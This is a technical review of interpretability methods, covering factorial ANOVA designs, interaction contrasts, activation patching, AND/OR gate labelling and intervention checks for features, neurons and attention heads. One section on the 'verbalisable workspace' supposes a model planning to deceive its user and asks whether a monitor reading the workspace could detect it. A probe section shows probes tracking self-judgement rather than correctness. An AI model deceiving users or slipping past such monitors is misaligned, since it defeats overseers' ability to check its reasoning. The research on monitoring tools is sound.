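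The unit of analysis is also unclear. The F statistic and its p-value imply roughly 75 to 110 residual degrees of freedom. If the three words that Claflin lists for each group are the complete sets, the 12 words could supply only 8 degrees of freedom, so the analysis probably counted the same words many times. That would be the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, and the result might not hold for other words. The interaction was significant at all three reported clamp values, with p-values of 0.0273, 0.0257 and 0.0397, but these tests aren't independent because they used the same words and clamped the same feature, and none would remain significant after Holm's correction for multiple tests.

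Clamping feature 1113 produced no systematic pattern, nor did clamping the linear part of the network. But feature 1113 is a weak control because Claflin picked it for not responding to the texts. Features that respond as strongly as 4022 would be better controls. The first F can't make up for the weakness of the second. According to Guo and colleagues, the limits of activation-based scores apply to correlations, rank tests and differences between class means, and an ANOVA score also compares class means.

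### Dictionaries that include products

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, built products into the sparse autoencoder itself. Their example is "Starbucks". An ordinary autoencoder can give the company a feature of its own, or it can activate "star" and "coffee" together, but then the reconstruction is the same as for a text that happens to mention both. PolySAE leaves the first layer unchanged and adds terms to the second:

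x ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ fᵢfⱼdᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ fᵢfⱼfₖdᵢⱼₖ

Each pair or triple of features has its own direction, and training sets the weights λ₂ and λ₃. If "star" and "coffee" each switch between 0 and 1, the interaction contrast of an ordinary reconstruction is zero by construction, but the product terms can make it nonzero. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, so PolySAE builds all the pair directions from a small shared set, which adds about 3% to the parameter count for GPT-2 Small.

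Koromilas and colleagues compared the two designs on four language models and three types of autoencoder. Probes that used PolySAE's features had F1 scores about 8% higher on average, with similar reconstruction error. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected. The learned interaction weights had almost no correlation with how often two features occurred together (r = 0.06), compared with 0.82 for the covariance of ordinary features. The product terms therefore seem to capture more than co-occurrence. They could still be fitting incidental interactions, such as those from normalisation, because a product term will reduce the error wherever the effects of two features aren't additive.

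*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes the opposite approach of training features to interact less. A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several layers or models at once. The researchers derived a measure of how strongly features interact inside MLP layers and added it to the training loss as a penalty. When they kept only one feature per neuron for each input, crosscoders trained with the penalty retained 60% of the MLP's performance, compared with 10% for standard ones. So how much learned features interact depends partly on how the dictionary was trained, even when the language model is the same.

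### Two people and two colours

Much larger interactions appear in an experiment on three small models by Shu (2026), in *Shared Relations, Specific Choices*. The texts state facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue" and then ask about one of the two. The factors are the two people's colours, so the four versions are red and red, red and blue, blue and red, and blue and blue. For comparison, Shu also crossed two grammatical-number factors in sentences that test agreement. The response is the whole output vector of an attention block at the token that names the person in the question, and Shu calculated its interaction share in the same way as for the medication messages:

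| Interaction share | GPT-2 Small | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, early layer | 9.5% | 21.9% | 9.1% |
| Colours, middle layer | 48.9% | 82.5% | 65.0% |
| Colours, late layer | 59.4% | 68.7% | 42.3% |
| Grammatical number, all sampled layers | below 10% | below 10% | below 10% |

A single AND and a lookup table each give a share of one third. The shares in the middle layers are well above that, which suggests a code for whether the two colours match. A pure code of this kind would be 1 when the colours match and 0 when they don't, giving a share of 100%. Other measurements support this inference. In Qwen2.5, changing Lina from blue to red moved the activations in nearly opposite directions depending on Niko's colour (the cosine between the two changes was −0.82). A matching code would produce this pattern because the change creates a match when Niko is red and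 removes one when Niko is blue.

Shu also used the interaction direction found with two values to sort pairs drawn from three values into equal and unequal. Accuracy was 99.8% in Qwen2.5 and 99.9% in Llama-3.2, compared with 50% for guessing. In GPT-2 it was only 66.9%, so the inference is weaker there.

The code may mostly reflect repeated words. When different words stood for the same category, the interaction share fell from 48.0% to 6.0% in Qwen2.5, from 56.2% to 7.9% in Llama-3.2, and from 5.5% to 0.5% in GPT-2. GPT-2's interaction share also varied greatly between sets of texts: it started at 5.5% here but is 48.9% in the table.

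#### Why binding need not produce an interaction

Shu calls these experiments tests of binding, the link between each person and the right colour. But the interaction term alone can only show whether the two colours differ, not who has which colour. In the ANOVA equation, let a be Lina's colour and b Niko's, with +1 for red and −1 for blue. "Lina is red and Niko is blue" and "Lina is blue and Niko is red" both have ab = −1, so their interaction terms are identical. The two sentences differ by 2(α − β), which consists entirely of main effects.

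A standard theory of binding leads to the same conclusion. In a tensor product representation, each content vector is multiplied by a vector for its role, and the products are added. The two facts would be red × Lina + blue × Niko. Changing Lina's colour alters only the first product, so the effects of the two colours add and their interaction share is zero, even though the binding is perfect. An interaction would appear if the researcher crossed a colour with the person it belongs to. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted such products to the activations for sentences like "the actor will see the chef". The fits explained more than 60% of the variance in three language models and more than 90% in three sentence-embedding models. The models therefore probably compute Shu's large interaction in addition to binding.

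#### A third factor and new names

In another version, Shu crossed the two colours with the person in the question, which gave eight conditions. Between 82% and 94% of the two-colour interaction, depending on the model, was the same for both questions. Shu also fitted a single interaction direction on 128 sets of names and tested it on 64 sets of new names. That direction accounted for 80% to 89% of the interaction for the new names, so the result isn't specific to Lina and Niko.

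The most useful control added shapes. Interactions between two colours or between two shapes had shares of 41% to 59%, whether or not the question was about that property. The shares for interactions between a colour and a shape were 0.1%, 1.1% and 0.4%. The task doesn't require a model to compare a colour with a shape, so these values estimate the incidental interaction for these texts. They are about as small as the median of 0.56% that Houghton and colleagues measured in networks trained on an additive language.

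Shu resampled complete groups of sentences to get confidence intervals and applied Holm's method to the 21 original comparisons, which were grouped into four families. Some of the later analyses, including the one with three values, used their own procedures. The interaction also had some effect on the answers. Shu removed it and then added back a version estimated from other names, which brought the outputs closer to their original values than a random direction of equal size did. The difference was less than a hundredth of a logit in all three models.

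In a related experiment on an image classifier, Shu (2026), in *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?*, weakened one of two groups of 384 units and measured how much a change in the background affected the output. The output was either of two class margins, each the difference between two classes' logits. The changes in the background's effect, in hundred-thousandths of a logit, were:

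| | Margin A | Margin B |
|---|---|---|
| First group weakened | +19.25 | −10.90 |
| Second group weakened | −7.64 | +40.50 |

The interaction is a crossover, with a contrast of 78.3. Shu chose the groups on one set of images and tested them on 264 others, so selection doesn't explain the result. As in Claflin's clamping test, the factors are the group of units and the output, not two properties of the input. The result is therefore good evidence that the same units can strengthen an effect on one output and weaken it on another, but it doesn't test for conjunctions.

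### Correct answers and answers a model believes

Researchers often train probes to tell from a model's activations whether its answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, points out that a model's judgement of its own answer is usually right. A probe could therefore be detecting that judgement instead of correctness, and most answers would not show the difference.

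Lu crossed the two. The first index below is 1 if the answer is correct, and the second is 1 if the model endorses it:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | m₁₁ | m₁₀ |
| Wrong | m₀₁ | m₀₀ |

Each m is now the mean activation vector of a cell. The usual comparison is close to m₁₁ − m₀₀, because most answers fall into those two cells. With α for correctness and β for self-judgement in the ANOVA equation,

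m₁₁ − m₀₀ = 2α + 2β

so the usual comparison is the sum of the two main effects. Averaging the four cells with equal weight separates them:

- **Correctness:** ½[(m₁₁ − m₀₁) + (m₁₀ − m₀₀)] = 2α
- **Self-judgement:** ½[(m₁₁ − m₁₀) + (m₀₁ − m₀₀)] = 2β

The interaction vector γ cancels in both lines. Lu treats it as a nuisance to remove, but a researcher testing the medication feature would want to keep it.

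The data came from four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Lu used two sets of questions, one mathematical and one about film actors. Each model answered every question eight times, and Lu kept questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer. Lu then used a separate prompt to ask the model whether the answer was correct, and discarded pairs with a hesitant judgement. The activations came from the last token of the answer, before that prompt.

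The informative answers are those where correctness and self-judgement disagree. Lu first took the average difference between correct and wrong answers in one subject and used it to rank these answers in the other subject. In all eight tests, wrong answers that the model endorsed tended to rank above correct ones that it rejected. The AUROC for this reversed order was between 0.57 and 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. So a probe trained only on correctness labels had mainly tracked self-judgement.

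The separated directions gave a similar result. The self-judgement direction transferred between subjects in all eight tests, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction had an AUROC of 0.17 to 0.44, so it usually ranked wrong answers above correct ones. The factorial analysis separates the two average effects, but equal weighting doesn't stop their directions from overlapping, so a probe built from one can still respond to the other property. If we score answers by their position along the correctness direction α, the average score of correct but rejected answers minus that of wrong but endorsed answers is proportional to |α|² − α·β, where β is the self-judgement direction. This difference is negative when β is longer than α and overlaps with it enough.

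Nobody assigned answers to the four cells, so the cells may differ in other ways. For instance, correct answers that a model rejects could come from harder questions. To check this, Lu compared answers to the same question and adjusted for their length and probability, and the gap between the two directions remained. The sample consists of confident judgements on questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so it can't show how often a model misjudges ordinary answers.

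*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) describes a similar two-way ANOVA of both stated confidence and probe outputs, with correctness and the model's decision as the factors. It reports partial η² for each main effect, which is the variation due to the effect divided by the sum of that variation and the residual variation. Unlike the interaction share, partial η² compares an effect with noise, so the values for different effects don't add up to 1.

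### Roles in the verbalisable workspace

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a small part of the residual stream that they call a verbalisable workspace. Each of its directions is linked to a token the model could produce, so a monitor could in principle read it as a list of words. But the list would be the same for a model that is planning to deceive its user and one that has noticed its user planning to deceive it. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the workspace also contains roles, such as who is deceiving whom, in Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models.

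Their design crosses a person's role with the person's position in the sentence. With active and passive sentences, it looks like this:

| | Doctor comes first | Doctor comes second |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor gives treatment | The doctor treated the nurse. | The nurse was treated by the doctor. |
| Doctor receives treatment | The doctor was treated by the nurse. | The nurse treated the doctor. |

The active sentences are on one diagonal and the passive ones on the other, so here the interaction between role and position is the same as the effect of voice. Averaging over position removes the effects of both word order and voice from the comparison between roles. Dawlah and colleagues used 600 such families per model, with three pairs of people and four grammatical constructions.

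A linear probe on the full residual stream at the end of the sentence identified the role with 98% to 99% accuracy. On the workspace part alone, accuracy was 57% to 59%, slightly below that of a random subspace with the same number of dimensions (59% to 64%). A probe on the rest of the stream was almost as accurate as one on the full stream. These probes were tested on the same pairs of people they were trained on. None of them worked on a new pair at the end of the sentence, so even the high scores aren't evidence of a general code for roles.

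The second experiment does look for an interaction. Dawlah and colleagues pushed the activations along a direction fitted to a person's role, then measured the log-odds that the model would name that person as the one who acted. If the push only makes the model more likely to output "the doctor", it raises the log-odds by the same amount in both kinds of sentence, and the gap between them doesn't change. If the push changes which person the model represents as acting, the gap should shrink. The change in the gap is an interaction contrast between the role and the push. They reversed its sign so that binding would give a positive score, and averaged over pushes in both directions.

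On the larger Gemma model, the interaction score was −0.013 with a weak push and −0.181 with a push four times as strong. As a control, pushing along the direction of a person who wasn't in the sentence gave −0.016 and −0.216. The interaction was about as large as in the control, and it had the opposite sign from what binding predicts. The other two models also showed no effect beyond the controls.

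The statistics avoid several of the problems in Claflin's study. Each family counts as one observation, the main test is a sign-flip test, and Holm's method corrects the results for separate constructions and pairs. A positive verdict requires a score that is significant and also lies outside the range of the control pushes. Without the second requirement, a small but consistent effect of pushing the model in any direction could have counted as binding.

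The null result may only mean that the intervention was too weak. As a check, the researchers tried to replace one person with another in the workspace, but this hardly changed the answers of any of the three models. However, removing the ten most active workspace directions at the person's name lowered the larger Gemma model's accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, with little effect on a test of remembering who was mentioned. Removing ten random directions did almost no damage. The workspace therefore seems to matter for roles in that model, although neither the probe nor the push showed how.

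### The studies compared

| Study | Factors | Component | Scale | Source of stimuli | Correction for multiple tests | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claflin, first test | Formality × emotion of the text | One of 7,500 features of an added network | Activation | Gemini | None reported | The feature distinguishes the kinds of text, perhaps additively |
| Claflin, clamping | Formality × emotion of output words | The same feature | Change in logits | Gemini | None reported | Weak evidence that some word groups change more than others |
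| Shu | One person's colour × the other's, then × the question | Output of an attention block | Activation vector | Templates | Holm's method for the original comparisons | Large interaction, probably for same and different |
| Lu | Correctness × self-judgement | Directions in the residual stream | Ranking of answers | The models' own answers | None reported; shuffled labels and random directions as controls | The signal that transfers is self-judgement |
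| Dawlah and colleagues | Role × position, role × push | Verbalisable workspace | Probe accuracy, log-odds | Templates | Holm's method | No binding beyond the controls, except when removing directions in one model |

Only Shu measured an interaction between two input properties in the model's own activations, and did so for a whole vector. None of the studies based its conclusions on the four cell means of a single component, so none has tested for a conjunctive pattern.

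### Single neurons

No one seems to have counted interacting neurons in language models yet, as researchers have in monkeys' prefrontal cortex. Several papers from 2026 contain good candidates for a factorial test. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes neurons in a Llama model whose activity rises and falls regularly as the sum of two numbers increases. They make up 0.2% of the MLP neurons in one layer, but when the researchers disabled the other 99.8%, accuracy on addition fell only from 95% to 86%.

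A neuron can respond to the sum of two numbers without its response being the sum of a separate response to each number. For example, a neuron that is active whenever the total is even fires for two even numbers or two odd ones, but not for one of each. Crossing the parity of the first number with that of the second would give an interaction share of 100% and no main effects. This is inferred from the regular pattern in the paper's plots, which show each neuron's average activation for every total. Such an average could hide a neuron that responds to 3 + 4 but not to 5 + 2. A table with one number in the rows and the other in the columns would reveal it.

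*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports an interaction for groups of neurons. The researchers located the neurons that mattered most for Chinese or for English in 17 models, switched off each group, and measured how much worse the model predicted text in each language. The interaction between the language of the neurons and the language of the text was positive in all 17 models. A positive interaction doesn't establish that a model has separate neurons for the two languages, because the interaction is the sum of two selectivities and can be positive when only one of them is. Chinese selectivity was significant in every model, but English selectivity was indistinguishable from zero in 12, so only five models showed both.

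Other studies use the terms of factorial designs but don't cross any factors. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses ANOVA F statistics to find neurons for roles such as agent, time and place, but role is the only factor, so it can't test for an interaction. Switching off the agent neurons reduced performance on role labelling in the two smaller models but improved it in the two larger ones, by 14.4% in one case, so a high F was evidently a poor guide to which neurons helped with the task in the larger models.

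Some neuron labels already describe a conjunction. Arora and colleagues describe one neuron that fires at the end of a noun phrase joined by "and", such as "the doctor and the nurse". The label combines two conditions, the end of a noun phrase and an earlier "and", but a neuron that added a separate signal for each could get the same label. The missing cells, where only one condition holds, are easy to write. "The doctor near the nurse" ends a noun phrase without "and". The neuron can also be read at the second "the" in the original phrase, which comes after "and" but before the end.

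Testing neurons could also answer questions about some learned features. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary trained to imitate an MLP, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features closely match individual neurons. For these features, the matching neuron's activation predicted when the feature would fire with a median AUROC of at least 0.977. With the neuron, a researcher can also measure the two signals that its gate multiplies and check whether either already contained the interaction.

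## How can one show that a component computes the conjunction itself?

A component can show a perfect conjunctive pattern without computing the conjunction itself. An earlier layer may have combined the signals for "medication" and "child", and every later component that reads the combined signal can then have the same four cell means. "This feature detects children asking about medication" could therefore mean that the feature's response is conjunctive, that the feature itself computes the conjunction, or that the model uses the result. Cell means from written messages are evidence only about the response. To test for computation and use, the researcher has to measure what the component reads and intervene on the model's activations.

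### Comparing what a component reads and writes

Because a simple neuron's pre-activation is a sum, the researcher can trace its interaction contrast to particular contributions. In this invented neuron, one of them already contains an interaction:

| Contribution | Neither | Medication only | Child only | Both | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic signal | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Age signal | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
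| An earlier neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Bias | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Pre-activation | −2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| ReLU output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The earlier neuron supplies 3 of the 4.5, and this neuron's threshold adds the other 1.5. Someone who looked only at the output would attribute all 4.5 to this neuron.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) produces such breakdowns for one prompt at a time. Its attribution graphs connect a prompt's active features, and the connections into a feature add up to its pre-activation. Comparing the graphs for an item's four versions would show which connections contribute to an interaction.

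### Adding the two signals by hand

A factorial intervention keeps the text fixed and varies the internal signals. The researcher picks an early layer and averages its activation vectors within each cell. Two differences then stand for the two properties:

medication vector = m₁₀ − m₀₀, child vector = m₀₁ − m₀₀

The researcher runs a "neither" message, such as an adult's question about gravity, four times: unchanged, with the medication vector added, with the child vector added, and with both added. The interaction contrast of the inserted vectors is zero by construction, so any interaction in the component's response must arise between the layer where they are added and the component. Main effects would be a poor choice for these vectors because they average over the "both" cell, so if the layer already had a conjunctive signal, each main effect would include half of it.

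Repeating this at several layers shows where the conjunction arises. Suppose the medication feature is in layer 20:

| Vectors added after | Neither | Medication only | Child only | Both | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Layer 12 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Layer 16 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| No vectors, four written messages | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

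Separate signals inserted after layer 12 recreate three quarters of the natural interaction. Inserted after layer 16, they recreate almost none of it, because the feature depends on a merged signal that layers 13 to 16 normally write. The feature therefore responds to the conjunction but doesn't compute it. If the interaction contrast had stayed near 2.7 with the signals inserted directly before the feature, that would have shown that the feature computes the conjunction itself.

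The message still contains "I'm fifty", so a later attention head may bring that information to the topic word and weaken the inserted child signal. The researcher should therefore add matching vectors at every token where the versions differ. Claflin's clamping and Shu's removal of an interaction were also interventions, but they tested effects on the output rather than how the interaction arose.

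### When an intervention leaves the normal range

The runs with one added vector produce, on average, activations that real messages also produce, but the run with both vectors may produce activations that no message does. Whether the pattern looks conjunctive depends on the run with both.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a small example of a misleading intervention in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Their network has three ReLU units and chooses class A if the units' total is above zero. Inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. Adding the average difference between the classes to inputs from class B changes the decision to A, which seems to confirm that the network uses this difference. But for one of the two class B inputs, the change comes entirely from the third unit. If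 the sum of the medication and child vectors activated such a unit, an additive feature could be mistaken for an AND.

Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention, including adding mean differences and substituting a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, moved activations away from their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless, for example if the next layer's weights cancel them. Others change the output in one context but not in another, so testing with one base message isn't enough.

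The researcher can check whether the "both" run activates units that are silent on all natural messages, and how far its activations are from those produced by real questions from children about medication. Another useful control is to repeat the experiment with vectors of the same length for two unrelated properties. Halving the vectors is less informative, because a component that does compute a thresholded AND might then stay below its threshold.

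### AND and OR under activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another, so the researcher doesn't have to construct vectors. It uses a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which doesn't. Restoring a component (denoising) means copying its clean activation into the corrupted run, and corrupting it (noising) means copying its corrupted activation into the clean run.

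*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why restoring activations and corrupting them can give different results. If a later component needs both A and B, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. For an OR, restoring either input is enough to recover the behaviour, and corrupting just one has no effect.

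| Later component | Effect of restoring A alone | Effect of corrupting A alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Sum | ½ | ½ | 0 |

In factorial terms, restoring A measures m₁₀ − m₀₀ and corrupting it measures m₁₁ − m₀₁, so the last column is the interaction contrast.

Their invented example is a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the two words together. Corrupting either the head or the embedding of "Peace" breaks the completion, and when both are corrupted, restoring only one doesn't repair it. Restoring the neuron does, because its clean activation already reflects both words. Restoring any later component that only passes this signal on would also repair the completion, so a successful restoration doesn't show where the model computed the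 AND.

### Sorting the gates automatically

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this asymmetry to classify connections. They search for a circuit, the set of connections that matter for a task, once by corrupting connections and once by restoring them. They label a connection AND if only corrupting finds it, OR if only restoring finds it, and ADDER, their name for a sum, if both do.

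The gate labels in GPT-2 Small were checked by removing one or two connections into the same component and measuring how much the model's output probabilities changed. For AND gates, removing two connections changed the probabilities about as much as removing one. For OR gates, removing one had little effect. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. AND gates mostly joined parts with different functions. For example, an induction head, which continues repeated sequences, needed input both from a head that detects repeated words and from one that looks at the previous word. OR gates mostly joined parts with the same function, which suggests redundancy.

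The labels depend on the search as well as on the model. If one search keeps more connections than the other, some sums are labelled as AND or OR, so Chen and colleagues made the two circuits equal in size. One search method then found nearly equal numbers of all three gates, while another found far more ADDER connections. Cut-offs can also distort the labels. With a cut-off of 0.5, a connection whose effect is 0.55 when corrupted and 0.45 when restored would count as AND, although its interaction contrast is only 0.1. The combined circuits included more of the redundant connections than the usual circuits did, but they didn't reproduce the model's behaviour noticeably better.

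*CLUE* (2025) used the gates to make models forget selected information. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) then used them in *Navigating by Old Maps* to track circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B during fine-tuning. The important connections moved substantially, more in attention than in the MLPs, even for a task the model had already mastered. In an arithmetic test, training only 800 components chosen using the original circuit worked no better than training 800 random ones. Evidence that a component computes an AND may therefore not hold for a fine-tuned version of the same model.

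### From gate labels to interaction contrasts

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, report the interaction as a number instead of a label. They prove that the effect of corrupting a component equals the effect of restoring it plus the interaction contrast between that component and the rest of the model.

They applied this to GPT-2 Small on Khera's task, where a sentence about Mary and John ends "John gave a drink to" and the right answer is "Mary". The response was the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Restoring the most important "name mover" head, which copies the right name to the output, raised this difference by 2.58, while corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.29. The contrast was therefore −2.28, as expected from an OR. Heads that help detect the repeated name had almost no effect when restored but a clear effect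 when corrupted, which is closer to an AND.

The sign of the contrast alone is still ambiguous, because a positive contrast can come from negative effects that partly overlap, as with "bad" and "awful". For example, two heads that promote the wrong name also had positive contrasts, because they did less harm in the clean run than in the corrupted one.

The contrast also doesn't identify the partner in the interaction, since "the rest of the model" is one of the two factors. Finding the partner requires patching two specific components in all four combinations. All 36 pairs between the heads that detect repetition and the heads that use their signal had positive contrasts, of up to 0.50. (The paper's pairwise measure has the opposite sign.)

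An interaction can go undetected when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar. When the prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, ranking GPT-2 Small's heads by the effect of corrupting them gave almost the same order as ranking them by the effect of restoring them, with a correlation of 0.996. The correlation was 0.51 for the name task with three new names in the corrupted prompt.

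### What the weights add

The two signals that a gated neuron multiplies are readings of the same activation vector through different weights. One reading, the gate, first passes through a nonlinear function. Let a and b be 1 when the medication and child signals are present and 0 otherwise. If the gate has weights g₁ and g₂ for them and the other reading has u₁ and u₂, then, ignoring the nonlinear function,

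output = (g₁a + g₂b)(u₁a + u₂b)

The response is g₁u₁ to medication alone and g₂u₂ to a child alone, and the interaction contrast is g₁u₂ + g₂u₁. If the gate responds only to medication and the other reading responds only to the child, g₂ and u₁ are zero, so both single-property responses are zero and the component computes a pure AND.

Weights on their own can mislead. Ameisen and colleagues found that features can have large weights between them even if they are never active together. The researcher should therefore also record both readings on real messages:

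| Neuron | Reading | Neither | Medication only | Child only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes the AND | Gate | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| | Other reading | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| | Output | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Passes it on | Gate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| | Other reading | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| | Output | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

The two neurons' outputs are nearly identical. To tell the neurons apart, the researcher multiplies the gate from the medication-only message by the other reading from the child-only message. The product is 2.0 × 2.0 = 4.0 for the neuron that computes the AND and 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2 for the one that passes it on.

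Attention multiplies too. A head's attention score for two tokens depends on a query from the token that is attending and a key from the token it may attend to. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split this score into pairs of features:

score = Σ wᵢⱼ qᵢ kⱼ + terms for constants and errors

where qᵢ is the activation of feature i at the query token, kⱼ is the activation of feature j at the key token, and wᵢⱼ comes from the head's weights. Each product is zero unless both features are active. A head could therefore combine "medication" at "ibuprofen" with "child" at "nine" and attend strongly only when both are present. However, tokens compete for a head's attention, so a high score doesn't guarantee much of it.

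### Digit pairs in addition

Ameisen and colleagues studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers. Some features responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and these fed features for sums ending in 5. They plotted each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which amounts to a complete factorial design with 100 levels per factor.

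The pair features also solve a problem that a single threshold can't. Suppose a feature receives separate signals for digits x and y, and let f(x, y) be its pre-activation. Because the signals add,

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be too. A feature that responded to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it couldn't be a detector for sums of 5. The model can still detect these sums by first detecting particular pairs and then combining the pairs that have the same sum.

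The researchers tested this account by suppressing features, setting each to the negative of its original activation. Suppressing the last-digit feature of either number also suppressed the pair features and the later features for sums ending in 5, but left the features for the approximate size of the sum mostly intact. When they suppressed the feature for the last digit 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. Suppressing the pair features spread the answer over a range of about 5.

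This is good evidence that the pair features depend on both digits and affect the answer. The interventions weren't fully factorial, because nobody added the signals for 6 and 9 to a different sum to see whether the pair features appeared. Transcoder features are never naturally negative, so the interventions pushed them outside their normal range. As with a sparse autoencoder, the threshold that separates one pair from the others isn't part of the model.

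### Is the banana yellow?

Kamath and colleagues found a different kind of combination when they asked the same model whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They found "concordance heads", whose attention scores rose when a colour feature on the query side matched the banana features on the key side, and "discordance heads", whose scores rose when it didn't. Banana with yellow raised the concordance heads' scores, and banana with red lowered them. The researchers had instead expected the model to work out the banana's colour and then compare it with the colour in the question.

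They then kept the yellow prompt but strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the heads' query input. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended to it more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind could also change the answer.

The intervention showed that the colour signal controls these heads, but it varied only one of the two factors. A two-by-two version would also replace the banana with a strawberry. A head that checks whether fruit and colour match should then respond more strongly to red than to yellow, producing a crossover interaction, whereas a head that simply responds more strongly to yellow would do so for both fruits. The heads played similar roles when the model checked sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, so it is unlikely that they simply respond to yellow.

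### Removing the component

To test whether the model uses the medication feature, the researcher can hold its activation at the resting value of 0.1 and measure the model's behaviour in all four cells. Suppose the response is the log-odds that the model advises the user to ask a parent or a doctor:

| | Neither | Medication only | Child only | Both | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model intact | −3.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
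| Feature removed | −3.0 | −1.1 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Effect of the feature | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

The feature accounts for 2.4 of the 3.0 units of interaction in the behaviour. Removing it has tiny effects in the other three cells, but this is weak evidence because the feature is hardly active there. A stricter test is to raise the feature to 4.0 on an adult's question about medication. If the model then advises the adult to ask a parent, the feature can produce the behaviour without a child in the text, although the mixture of signals may again be outside the normal range.

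The model may use the feature even if the measured effect is small, because other components sometimes compensate when one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, the feature's effect of 2.5 could shrink to 0.75.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by holding some later components at their original values so that they can't compensate. Holding all of them would also block any effect that normally passes through them, so the method averages over random selections of components to hold. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, removing the main name movers alone had an effect of 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups. With the correction, the effect was 1.16 for the main group and 0.60 for the backups.

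They also measure whether the damage is specific. "Kill" is the loss from removing a circuit divided by the loss from patching all candidate components, and "net" is the kill on the target task minus the average damage to other tasks. For the medication feature, the other three cells can serve as the other tasks. If removing the feature lowers the log-odds in the "both" cell by 2.5, and patching everything would lower them from 3.0 to −3.0, the kill is 2.5/6 = 0.42. Subtracting the average damage in the other cells leaves a net of 0.41. The researcher should include unrelated tasks in that average, since removing a component required for all fluent text would also change the model's advice to children.
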